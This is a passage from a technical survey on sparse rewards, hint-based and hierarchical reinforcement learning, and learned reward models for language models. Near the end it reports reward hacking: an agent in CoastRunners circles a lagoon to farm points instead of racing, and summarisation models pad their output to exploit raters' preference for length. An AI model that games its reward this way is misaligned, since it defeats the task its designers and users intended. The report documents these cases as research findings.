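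The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. With it, the model solved about the same share of problems at least once in eight attempts as it did with ordinary training, but its outputs became uncontrollably random and never recovered. This resembles the noisy television, because the bonus rewards unpredictability whether or not it helps solve the problem.

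The second was looser clipping, which lets a rare success change the policy more in one update. With this change, the model also became more random but did not solve noticeably more problems.

The third was to train for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in the hope that the model would try a wider range of approaches. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p

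The gradient is still a multiple of ∇p, which the learner has to estimate from successful attempts. If there are none, a larger multiplier doesn't help. In the experiment, performance got worse as k increased.

### Ray interference

Training on easier problems does not always give a model skills that help it solve more of the hard ones. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but progress soon levelled off, and it ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

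They attribute this to ray interference, an effect other researchers had described in multi-task training. With a policy gradient, the model learns most from problems it already sometimes solves. Because one network handles all the problems, each update that improves it on the easy ones also changes how it approaches the hard ones, and may make rare successes there even rarer. The model therefore masters the easy problems before it makes progress on the hard ones.

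To isolate the effect of easy problems on learning hard ones, researchers trained a model on one hard problem paired with one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. An easy problem with similar wording did much less harm, even though the model's initial success rate was about the same on both easy problems.

### A hint from a known solution

Qu and colleagues address this by giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution as a hint. For each hard problem, they try hints of several lengths and pick the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. They instruct it to continue from the hint, and the reward still depends only on the final answer.

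The hint is part of the question, so training never makes the model more likely to write the hint itself. Imitation differs in this respect, and it did badly in the tests. After fine-tuning on the full human solutions, 2.0% of the model's attempts at the hard problems succeeded, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reward training. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.1% to 33.9%.

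Learning with a hint can help the model later, when it has to work without one. If someone leads the robot through the first 10 junctions of the maze, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the charger by coin flips. Once it has learned the last 10 turns, it starts again from the entrance without a guide. It now has to find only the first 10 turns by chance, so its chance of success is again 1 in 1,024. If one success is enough to learn from, the robot needs about 2,000 episodes in total instead of a million.

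A language model has to reach a similar point in its reasoning, though not the identical text. Qu and colleagues think it does so because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model working from a hint revisits ideas close to the start of the problem and learns to continue from those as well. They tested this by telling the model not to restate any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

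The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than the AIME.

| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard with hints, and 256 easy | 14.3 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
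| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard with hints, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The rise from 48% to 58% highlighted in the paper's summary is the AIME result with hints and 256 easy problems. The same mixture reached 57.2% without hints, a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem exam, so nearly all of the rise came from the easy problems.

Hints helped much more on the hard problems. When the model also trained on 1,000 easy problems, hints raised its success rate on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. The model had trained on these hard problems, so the figures show that it learned to solve them but not that it could solve new ones of the same difficulty. The best evidence of a wider benefit comes from the HMMT, where hints raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 60.1% to 70.4% with the same training mixture.

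### Hints that the model writes itself

A human solution may not be at the right level for a particular model. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model condense a reference solution into a short plan to use as a hint. The model gets a hint only on problems where all its attempts have failed, and it rewrites the plans as it improves. Across six benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2.0 points higher on average with this method than with GRPO. The method also let the model learn from about 10% more of the training problems.

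The model writes the hint, but the information in it still comes from someone else's solution.

### Revising a failed attempt

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) revises a language model's failed attempts using only the correct final answer. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The method keeps the model fixed and adjusts the embeddings of the first 80% of a failed attempt in ten small steps. These steps make the correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while keeping the text fluent. The model then writes a new ending from the altered opening. If the new answer is correct, the method converts the opening back into tokens and adds the revised attempt to the training data.

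A further restriction allows each step to move an embedding only towards that of a real token. Without it, the adjusted embeddings could encode the answer in a form that means nothing as text. When the researchers removed the restriction, the average share of test problems solved within 32 attempts fell from 53.5% to 26.1%.

In an analysis of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method found at least one correct solution to about 40% of the problems on which every ordinary attempt had failed. The next table shows how training on such problems affected two models. It gives the average share of problems solved within 32 attempts on four maths benchmarks.

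| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 44.8% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts per problem | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| GRPO with revised failures | 53.5% | 65.1% |

For the smaller model, revising failures took 7.2 hours of training, compared with 9.6 hours for doubling the number of attempts. The larger model improved by less than one point, so the benefit may well shrink as models improve. The method also uses the final answer to guide the revision and then checks only that answer, so some of the recovered solutions may reach it by bad reasoning.

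### Grading the failures

When every attempt fails, GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, give them different penalties instead, without using an answer or a solution as a guide. They had noticed that on problems a model was about to solve for the first time, its failed attempts tended to be more uncertain near the beginning. Their method, NAPO, calculates for each failed attempt

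d = average uncertainty over the first 20% of tokens / average uncertainty over all tokens

where uncertainty is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It rescales d within the group so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and uses −d as the advantage. The attempt with the most uncertain opening gets the largest penalty. This may sound backwards, since such attempts looked the most promising. Zhu and colleagues argue that an update can redirect the model most easily where it still has alternatives, and that penalising a confident failure mostly wastes the update.

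A 7-billion-parameter model trained on hard problems with NAPO solved 80.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 70.0% when trained with GRPO, a difference of three problems. On the 2025 exam, the figures were 53.3% and 46.7%, a difference of two problems. With a single attempt per problem, NAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the 2025 exam (12.2% against 13.5%). Results with a Llama model were mixed.

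Grading the penalties seems to matter, since giving every failure the same small penalty scored 17.5 points lower than NAPO on the 2024 exam with 256 attempts. The evidence for the underlying explanation is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same point, the run with more early uncertainty solved about 120 previously unsolved training problems, and the other solved about 118.

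### Giving rare successes more weight

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change what the training tries to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average pass rate p. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log p, as in standard training on labelled data. The gradient of log p is

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

An improvement on a problem with a 1% pass rate therefore counts 50 times as much as an equal improvement on one with a 50% pass rate. This weighting counteracts the tendency of easy problems to dominate.

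The logarithm can also be written as a sum over numbers of attempts:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

A learner that makes N attempts can estimate the first N terms without bias, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first. To use all N, GRPO only has to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one success in 16 attempts, the correct solution then gets an advantage of 15 instead of 3.87. With eight successes, the two methods give the same advantages.

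The first N terms add up to a weight of (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p on ∇p. For very small p, this weight is close to N rather than 1/p, so with 16 attempts a problem can count at most 16 times as much as in ordinary training. MaxRL learns more from rare successes, but it has no mechanism for producing the first one, and if all the attempts fail, the update is zero, as in GRPO.

MaxRL works well when the model sometimes succeeds. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model on a million computer-generated mazes, after some imitation training so that it sometimes succeeded. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128. They also trained two Qwen3 models on maths. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to solve the same share of test problems.

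Two differences in method may explain why Qu and colleagues found that training for pass@k made things worse. They used a single value of k, whereas MaxRL keeps the ordinary pass@1 term and adds terms for larger k with decreasing weights. They also selected problems with almost no successes, which Tajwar and colleagues did not do.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

A trainer can also choose better tasks without changing the learning algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) describes several methods that select problems with a middling pass rate. If the pass rate is p, a 0-or-1 reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. At that rate, practically every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. At 1% or 99%, only about 15% of groups do.

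Measuring the pass rate also takes attempts, so these methods try to use few of them. SPEED-RL makes a few attempts at each problem, then makes the rest of its attempts on problems of moderate difficulty. DOTS measures difficulty on a small set of problems and estimates it for similar ones. Both methods produce a curriculum that gets harder as the model improves. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the most informative problems may weaken learning on unusual ones.

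Such a curriculum relies on skills carrying over from easier problems to harder ones. Qu and colleagues' results on ray interference suggest that this doesn't always happen, though they tested only one small model. Their table also contains evidence that skills do carry over, since adding easy problems improved the AIME score far more than adding hints did.

Another kind of curriculum keeps the same task but starts the learner near the goal. If the robot starts at the last junction of the maze, it reaches the charger after two attempts on average. It can then start one junction further back, with only one new turn to learn, and so on back to the entrance. If it remembers each turn, this takes about 40 attempts. Go-Explore's second phase similarly moves the starting point backwards along a known route. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simpler version for a robot arm that had to lift a box.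 They couldn't train it until they began half the episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that they could instead make the task easier by placing some of the targets on the table rather than in the air.

Self-play, which AlphaZero used, adjusts difficulty automatically. For tasks without an opponent, one model can set problems for another to solve. Designers usually reward the first model for problems that the second solves only some of the time, because rewarding it for every failure could lead it to set impossible problems. Yu and colleagues also describe systems that turn failures into new tasks, such as WebRL, which writes web-browsing tasks based on the ones an agent has failed.

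Each new task also needs a reliable way to check answers. When no program can do this, some methods treat the model's most common answer as correct. This can work on problems the model usually gets right, but on the hardest problems the most common answer is likely to be wrong.

### Hints presuppose solved problems

Hints from known solutions have the same limitation as point matching: they can't help with open research questions.

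Qu and colleagues can reply that people have already written solutions to most of the training problems, and that the model doesn't need hints after training. The aim is for the model to get better at solving problems in general, and its improvement on the HMMT is some evidence that it does. They accept that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. The model may then have to learn directly from the solution, and they leave open how to do this without the damage that imitation caused in their experiments.

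Methods that need less information only partly avoid the objection. LatentRevise doesn't need a worked solution, but it does need the correct answer, which an open question doesn't have. NAPO needs only a checker, but its gains are small and it can only steer the model away from failures. MaxRL also needs only a checker, but it can't learn until an attempt succeeds.

Go-Explore is the best example of a system that found its own demonstrations using only the game. Its method of returning to earlier states would be easy to copy, because a language model can return to any point in a proof by rereading the text up to there. It would be harder to decide which unfinished proofs count as the same state and which are worth returning to. In Montezuma's Revenge, a shrunken image of the screen was enough for this, but there is no equally simple way to compare unfinished proofs.

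## The view that long tasks should be learned at several levels

The robot in the maze has to get 20 decisions right. If each decision covered several junctions, the robot would have fewer to make and would be more likely to succeed a first time, without any extra reward or hint. Researchers call this approach hierarchical reinforcement learning, and they call a learner without levels "flat".

### Options

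Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave these larger decisions their standard form, the option. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a learner can choose among actions and longer options with the same method.

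The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from starting option o in state s. When the option stops after k steps in state s′, the learner updates the estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, "max" takes the value of the best option available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose each option in the maze covers five junctions, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. The last option reaches the charger on its fifth turn, so its value becomes 0.9⁴, or 0.66. On a later run, the option before it gets 0.9⁵ × 0.66, or 0.39. Carrying the value back to the entrance takes four updates, compared with 20 when learning from single turns.

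### What the options leave out

Suppose the robot has four options, each a fixed sequence of five turns. It now makes four choices among four options, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible routes.

| What the robot chooses from | Possible routes | Can it reach the charger? |
|---|---|---|
| Single turns | 1,048,576 | Always |
| Four options of five turns each | 256 | Only if they include every sequence it needs |
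| All 32 sequences of five turns | 1,048,576 | Always |

The saving comes from the 28 sequences that the robot no longer considers, since the last row shows that longer decisions alone save nothing. If the correct route needs one of those sequences, the robot can't reach the charger however long it trains. Four options picked at random could form the correct route in only one maze in 4,096, which exactly cancels the saving. Good options therefore contain knowledge about mazes, which someone or something has to supply.

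Sutton and colleagues showed the same problem in a grid of four rooms, with options that led from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. Planning with these options alone found the best policy in two rounds of calculation when the goal was in a hallway, but could never fully solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room. Adding single steps back fixed this, and planning was still much faster than with single steps only.

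In the maze, this repair can make the right route much harder to find by chance. A robot that picks at random from four options and two single turns has a 1 in 1,296 chance of choosing the right four options in a row. If one stretch of the route needs five single turns instead of an option, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.7 million, which is lower than if the robot chose every turn by flipping a coin.

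### Managers and workers

Designers can write options by hand for a building with hallways, but most hard tasks don't come with a list of useful options. Many systems therefore learn two levels at once. A manager makes a decision every few steps, and a worker chooses the actions in between. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two most successful designs.

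In one approach, which follows the 2017 option-critic method, the manager picks one of several workers. Every worker learns from the task's own reward, and the aim is for each to specialise in something useful.

In the other, which includes HIRO, the manager sets goals for one worker, such as reaching a position a few metres away. At each step the worker's reward is minus its distance from the goal, so it gets frequent feedback even when the task's reward is sparse. The manager learns from the task reward that accumulates while the worker pursues each goal.

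Learning both levels together is difficult because the worker's response to the same instruction from the manager changes as the worker learns. The manager's earlier experience may therefore be a poor guide to what an instruction does now.

### When hierarchy saves samples

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the savings can be large when a task contains the same subproblem many times. They divide the states into regions, such as the rooms of a building. M is the number of states in the largest region, including the states just outside its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of region. They bound the regret, which is the total reward a learner loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds are

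flat learner: H^(3/2) · |S| · √(|A|T)

learner that knows the regions: H^(3/2) · M · √(K|A|T)

where H is the length of an episode, |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. Take 100 identical rooms with 25 squares and four exits each. Then |S| is 2,500, M is 29 and K is 1, so the bound is about 86 times smaller. Average regret per episode falls with the square root of T, so the learner would need about 7,400 times fewer episodes for the same guarantee. If every room were different, K would be 100 and the saving would shrink to about 74 times.

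The learner must know from the start where the regions are and which ones are identical. The efficiency gain comes from applying what it learns in one region to all the identical ones, so the learner doesn't have to act through options to get it.

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that trains both levels at once. The regions are still given, and all subproblems must follow the same rules of movement. For sparse rewards, the paper's bound on the number of episodes is smaller than the bound for non-hierarchical learning by a factor equal to the number of regions.

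The proof requires that a worker scoring almost as well as the best worker on its subproblem also finishes in almost the same places and collects almost the same task reward on the way. These conditions can easily fail. If a worker earns 1 for the correct exit and 0.99 for another, it can get 99% of the best score while always leaving through the wrong exit, which ruins the manager's plan. In every example Jonsson and colleagues know of that meets the conditions, the best worker reaches a single end state with certainty.

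The tests used grids of small rooms, from 2 by 2 up to 18 by 18. The number of episodes the hierarchical method needed before it could guarantee a good policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat method became too slow to run at 11 by 11. With only a few rooms, the flat method could guarantee a good policy sooner, although the hierarchical method found one first.

A manager with too many options loses the advantage. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of samples a manager needs as proportional to

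|S| · |G| · |Ω| / ((1 − γⁿ)³ε²)

where |G| is the number of possible goals, |Ω| is the number of options, n is how many steps each option lasts and ε is the error allowed. With γ at 0.99, lengthening each decision from one step to ten makes this about 870 times smaller if the number of choices stays the same. But if the options have to cover every sequence of ten moves in four directions, there are about a million of them instead of four, and the two-level learner needs more samples than a flat one. This is the last row of the maze table again.

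*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes tasks in which a learner that knows the hierarchy has to plan at only two moments, while a learner without it has exponentially large regret. It also describes tasks where a hierarchy seems to fit, but relying on it loses reward in proportion to the length of the episode.

### Better exploration or better learning?

Nachum and colleagues tested where the benefit of hierarchy comes from, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push a block. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

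The researchers then trained a flat agent with 30% of its data taken from the hierarchical agent's experience. If the manager's larger decisions made learning easier, this flat agent should still have done worse than the hierarchical one. When it learned from rewards added up over several steps, it did about as well on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other. A flat agent with such rewards but without the hierarchical agent's experience had failed, so the improvement came from that experience.

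They also built two flat systems that copied only the way a hierarchy explores. One switched at random between an agent pursuing the task and an agent walking towards random positions. The other switched among five agents that all pursued the task. Each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Staying with one agent for several steps usually worked much better than switching at every step, probably because the robot then moved far enough to find something new.

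Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy had helped mostly by improving exploration, which suggests that much of the argument for learning at several levels is an argument for better exploration. But they tested only a few designs, gave the agents positions as ready-made goals, and didn't test whether workers trained on one task help with the next. *HAC Explore* (McClinton, Levy and Konidaris, 2021) later combined a hierarchy with random network distillation and did better than either part alone on difficult simulated robot tasks, including one that took more than 1,000 actions. A hierarchy can therefore still improve on a good novelty bonus.

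### Learning from turns instead of tokens

A language-model agent already works at two levels, writing tokens to form messages and exchanging messages with its environment. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to assign credit.

1. The agent works on a task, such as buying a product on a website, and the system stores every turn.
2. A critic learns Q(s, a), the expected return after sending message a when the conversation so far is s. It also learns V(s), the average of Q over the messages the agent might send.
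3. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) becomes the reward at the end of the message, and a policy gradient uses it to train the tokens.

The critic passes value back through a few dozen messages instead of thousands of tokens. It can also keep learning from old turns, whereas methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization need fresh attempts for every update. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about 100 times fewer samples than such methods, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the critic requires two more language models during training.

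Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the critic. Their method, GiGPO, makes use of the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. It compares what the agent did each time it was there. The advantage of an action is

A = A_episode + ω · A_step

where A_episode is the ordinary GRPO advantage, A_step compares the action with others taken from the same state, and ω sets how much the comparison counts.

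For example, an agent on a results page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it, for a reward of 1. In another attempt, it goes to the next page and never finds the item. If γ is 0.9, the discounted returns from the results page are 0.73 for opening the wrong item, 0.90 for opening the right item and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their mean gives step advantages of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. GRPO would give the same credit for opening the wrong item as for opening the right one.

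The two items score differently only because of discounting. With γ at 1, the usual setting for language models, they would score the same. The wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from the mistake.

Feng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on household tasks and online shopping. GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12% on the household tasks and more than 9% on shopping, with almost no extra computation. *Every Step Counts* (2026) objects that GiGPO still derives all its credit from final results and never evaluates the intermediate reasoning. Like GRPO, GiGPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. It also needs states to repeat, which they often do on a website but rarely do in a written proof.

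A language model can also be the manager, setting subgoals in words for a separate executor to carry out. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that plans over meaningful skills instead of motor commands. The model's knowledge from pre-training supplies the subgoals, so the robot doesn't have to discover them. The executor may still lack a skill that the plan needs. For example, a robot with one fixed way of opening doors will fail at a stuck door that has to be pushed and jiggled, even if the rest of its plan is good.

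### Training on a model's internal states

A model trained to predict one action at a time may already represent longer plans internally. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried to find these plans and use them as options. Earlier methods that learn options from reward, such as option-critic, often produced useless ones.

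The researchers used a grid world and a simulated four-legged robot. In both, the agent had to visit coloured places in a set order. Their method has three stages.

1. Train a model to predict the next action of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels saying where the expert was heading.
2. Keep this model fixed and train a second network, the metacontroller, to adjust its internal activations about halfway through its layers. A switch determines at each step whether to keep the current adjustment or replace it. During this stage, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including what happens later.
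3. Train a new policy with rewards to choose the adjustments, using only what has happened so far. Each choice stays in force until the switch changes it.

Without any labels, the metacontroller learned adjustments that each sent the agent towards a particular colour. The switch changed almost exactly when the expert turned to a new destination.

The final tasks used longer sequences of places, in orders the model had not seen, and gave a reward only for a complete sequence. When the pretrained model chose one action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts. GRPO therefore had almost no successes to learn from and made no progress in a million episodes. Reinforcement learning that chose among adjustments reached a high success rate in the same number of episodes. The success rate of CompILE, an older hierarchical method, stayed close to zero.

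A comparison by Kobayashi and colleagues complicates the conclusion that hierarchy mainly helps exploration. They trained a version whose switch changed the adjustment at every step. It also succeeded fairly often at the start, so it had enough rewards to learn from, but it failed to improve. They attribute this to credit assignment, since the full method makes far fewer decisions that need credit. However, the two versions also learned different adjustments, so how long each decision lasts may not be the only cause.

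The method also failed when the researchers trained the metacontroller and the base model together. In most of those runs, the switch changed only once, at the beginning. The useful options came from a model that had first been trained on its own to predict behaviour.

Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because they designed the tasks as sequences of subgoals and trained small models on them from scratch. They propose trying the method on reasoning in large language models, but nobody yet knows whether those models' internal states divide a proof into steps as neatly as the small models' states divide a walk between coloured places.

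### Flat training at scale

The main objection to learning at several levels is that flat training has often done as well, given enough experience or computing. Nachum and colleagues' flat agents are the most direct evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learned to check and revise its work from a final reward, without a manager or a list of options. In their survey, Yang and colleagues find that most reward training for language models uses the return of the whole response and no critic. This shows what developers prefer, but it isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because few developers have trained a hierarchical system with a similar budget.

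Supporters of hierarchy reply that tasks are getting longer. The household tasks used to test GiGPO take up to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, while agent episodes now routinely run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens in 200 turns, a turn-level critic passes value back through 200 decisions, while a token-level critic passes it back through 200,000. This is a good argument for crediting turns, which requires no knowledge of the task, but a weaker one for hand-built subgoals, which can still leave out a move that the task needs.

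Kobayashi and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their base model had no built-in hierarchy but still learned to represent subgoals, so designers may not need to build the levels in. But reinforcement learning over the model's single actions couldn't make use of those subgoals.

Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good, or which problems benefit from finding one. They compare a flat policy to a program in assembly language, which can run faster than any other but takes so long to write that most large projects would be impossible. A hierarchical agent, like a program in a higher-level language, tends to give up some final performance, but it learns from less experience.

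They also stress that discovering options takes episodes, and that the agent must save at least as many by using them. Suppose the robot needs 3 million episodes to discover its four options. If it only has to solve one maze, it should flip coins instead, which takes about a million episodes. If it has to solve several mazes built from the same five-turn pieces, each takes about 256 episodes once it has the options, so by the third maze it has used fewer episodes in total than it would have by flipping coins.

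## The view that open-ended tasks need a judged reward

Every method so far relies on a check for success, such as reaching a charger, matching a known answer or passing a set of tests. Essays, research plans and advice have no such check. To train models on these tasks, researchers usually have a person or another model judge each attempt, and accept that the judge will sometimes be wrong. A judge can give a weak essay 3 out of 10 instead of 0, so the reward is rarely sparse. The harder problem is specifying what the judge should reward.

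### Why a program can't mark an essay

A good answer usually has to meet several goals at once. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A program can measure all of these, but someone still has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk. An essay's qualities, such as clarity and originality, are hard even to measure.

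The result may also come too late. The obvious way to test a research plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) add that in medicine nobody can build a realistic enough simulator, and that learning from real trials raises ethical concerns.

Experts often disagree too. Goel and colleagues had three machine-learning experts compare each of 100 pairs of plans, and all three preferred the same plan in only 33 pairs. Overall, the experts chose one model's plans 70% of the time. If they had voted independently at that rate, they would have agreed unanimously on about 37 pairs by chance, so one expert's choice seems to have been a poor predictor of another's.

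People can also recognise some things they can't define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do backflips. Anyone can see whether it has done one, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip and nothing else.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) shows what can happen when designers use a formula anyway. In CoastRunners, the boat-racing game from the start of this report, players are supposed to finish a race quickly, but they earn points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward.

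The boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each loop to hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Longer training would probably just have made it better at circling.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, because it was not potential-based. On that view, the simple remedy is to remove the targets and reward only finishing the race. That remedy does not carry over to essay writing, which has no equivalent of finishing the race to reward. OpenAI's own suggestions included learning from human demonstrations and having people evaluate whole episodes.

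### What a single reward can express

For some goals, no suitable reward exists if it can depend only on the current state and action. For example, a letter has two paragraphs, and the writer may use British or American spelling but must use the same one in both. A reward function gives the first paragraph B₁ points for British spelling or A₁ for American, and the second paragraph B₂ or A₂. Both consistent letters should earn the highest possible total, M:

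B₁ + B₂ = M and A₁ + A₂ = M

The inconsistent letters earn B₁ + A₂ and A₁ + B₂. These two totals also add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes both consistent letters best therefore makes the inconsistent ones just as good.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this for an equivalent task with two states in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must never change direction. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward.

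The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the writer's state includes the first paragraph, the reward can be 1 when the spellings match. A language model's state already contains all the text so far, so this problem doesn't limit what the model can learn. But a judge still has to read the whole letter instead of scoring each paragraph separately.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over those histories. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

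1. For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Preferences never go round in a circle.
3. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
4. If one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
5. Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount.

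The first condition is the most doubtful for open-ended work. A reader may find one essay more original and another more accurate, and be unable to say that either is better or that they are equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can't express goals with incomparable parts like these. Goals with a fixed limit on harm can also break the third and fourth conditions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can describe any set of acceptable policies, provided they involve no randomness. But the training methods described so far need one number for each attempt, so someone still has to decide how to trade off the goals.

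When the conditions hold, Bowling and colleagues can construct the reward from the preferences. But nobody can list every preference, so researchers estimate the reward from a sample of them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare two attempts more consistently than they could score each one.

1. The policy acts, and a standard algorithm trains it to maximise the score r that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
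2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The penalty for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability the same, because only the difference between them matters.

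The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight other simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked almost as well as the true reward. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. The people comparing clips favoured any progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's own score. Learned rewards can therefore help with sparse rewards as well as with vague goals. In the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are hard to judge.

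In 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In that study, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI then used the same approach to teach models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

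The summaries also showed a weakness of learned rewards. The people comparing them tended to prefer longer ones, and the models learned to write as much as the limit allowed. When the researchers controlled for length, a larger model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. OpenAI warned that the method can teach a model a standard but can't be used to settle what the standard should be when people disagree.

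### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into written criteria that a judge can check one at a time, whereas a reward model gives a score with no explanation. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric-based rewards on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions.

A stronger model first reads a reference answer to each question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then writes 16 answers. For each answer and each criterion j, a judge model decides whether the answer meets the criterion (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j:

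r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

GRPO then uses these rewards as usual. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

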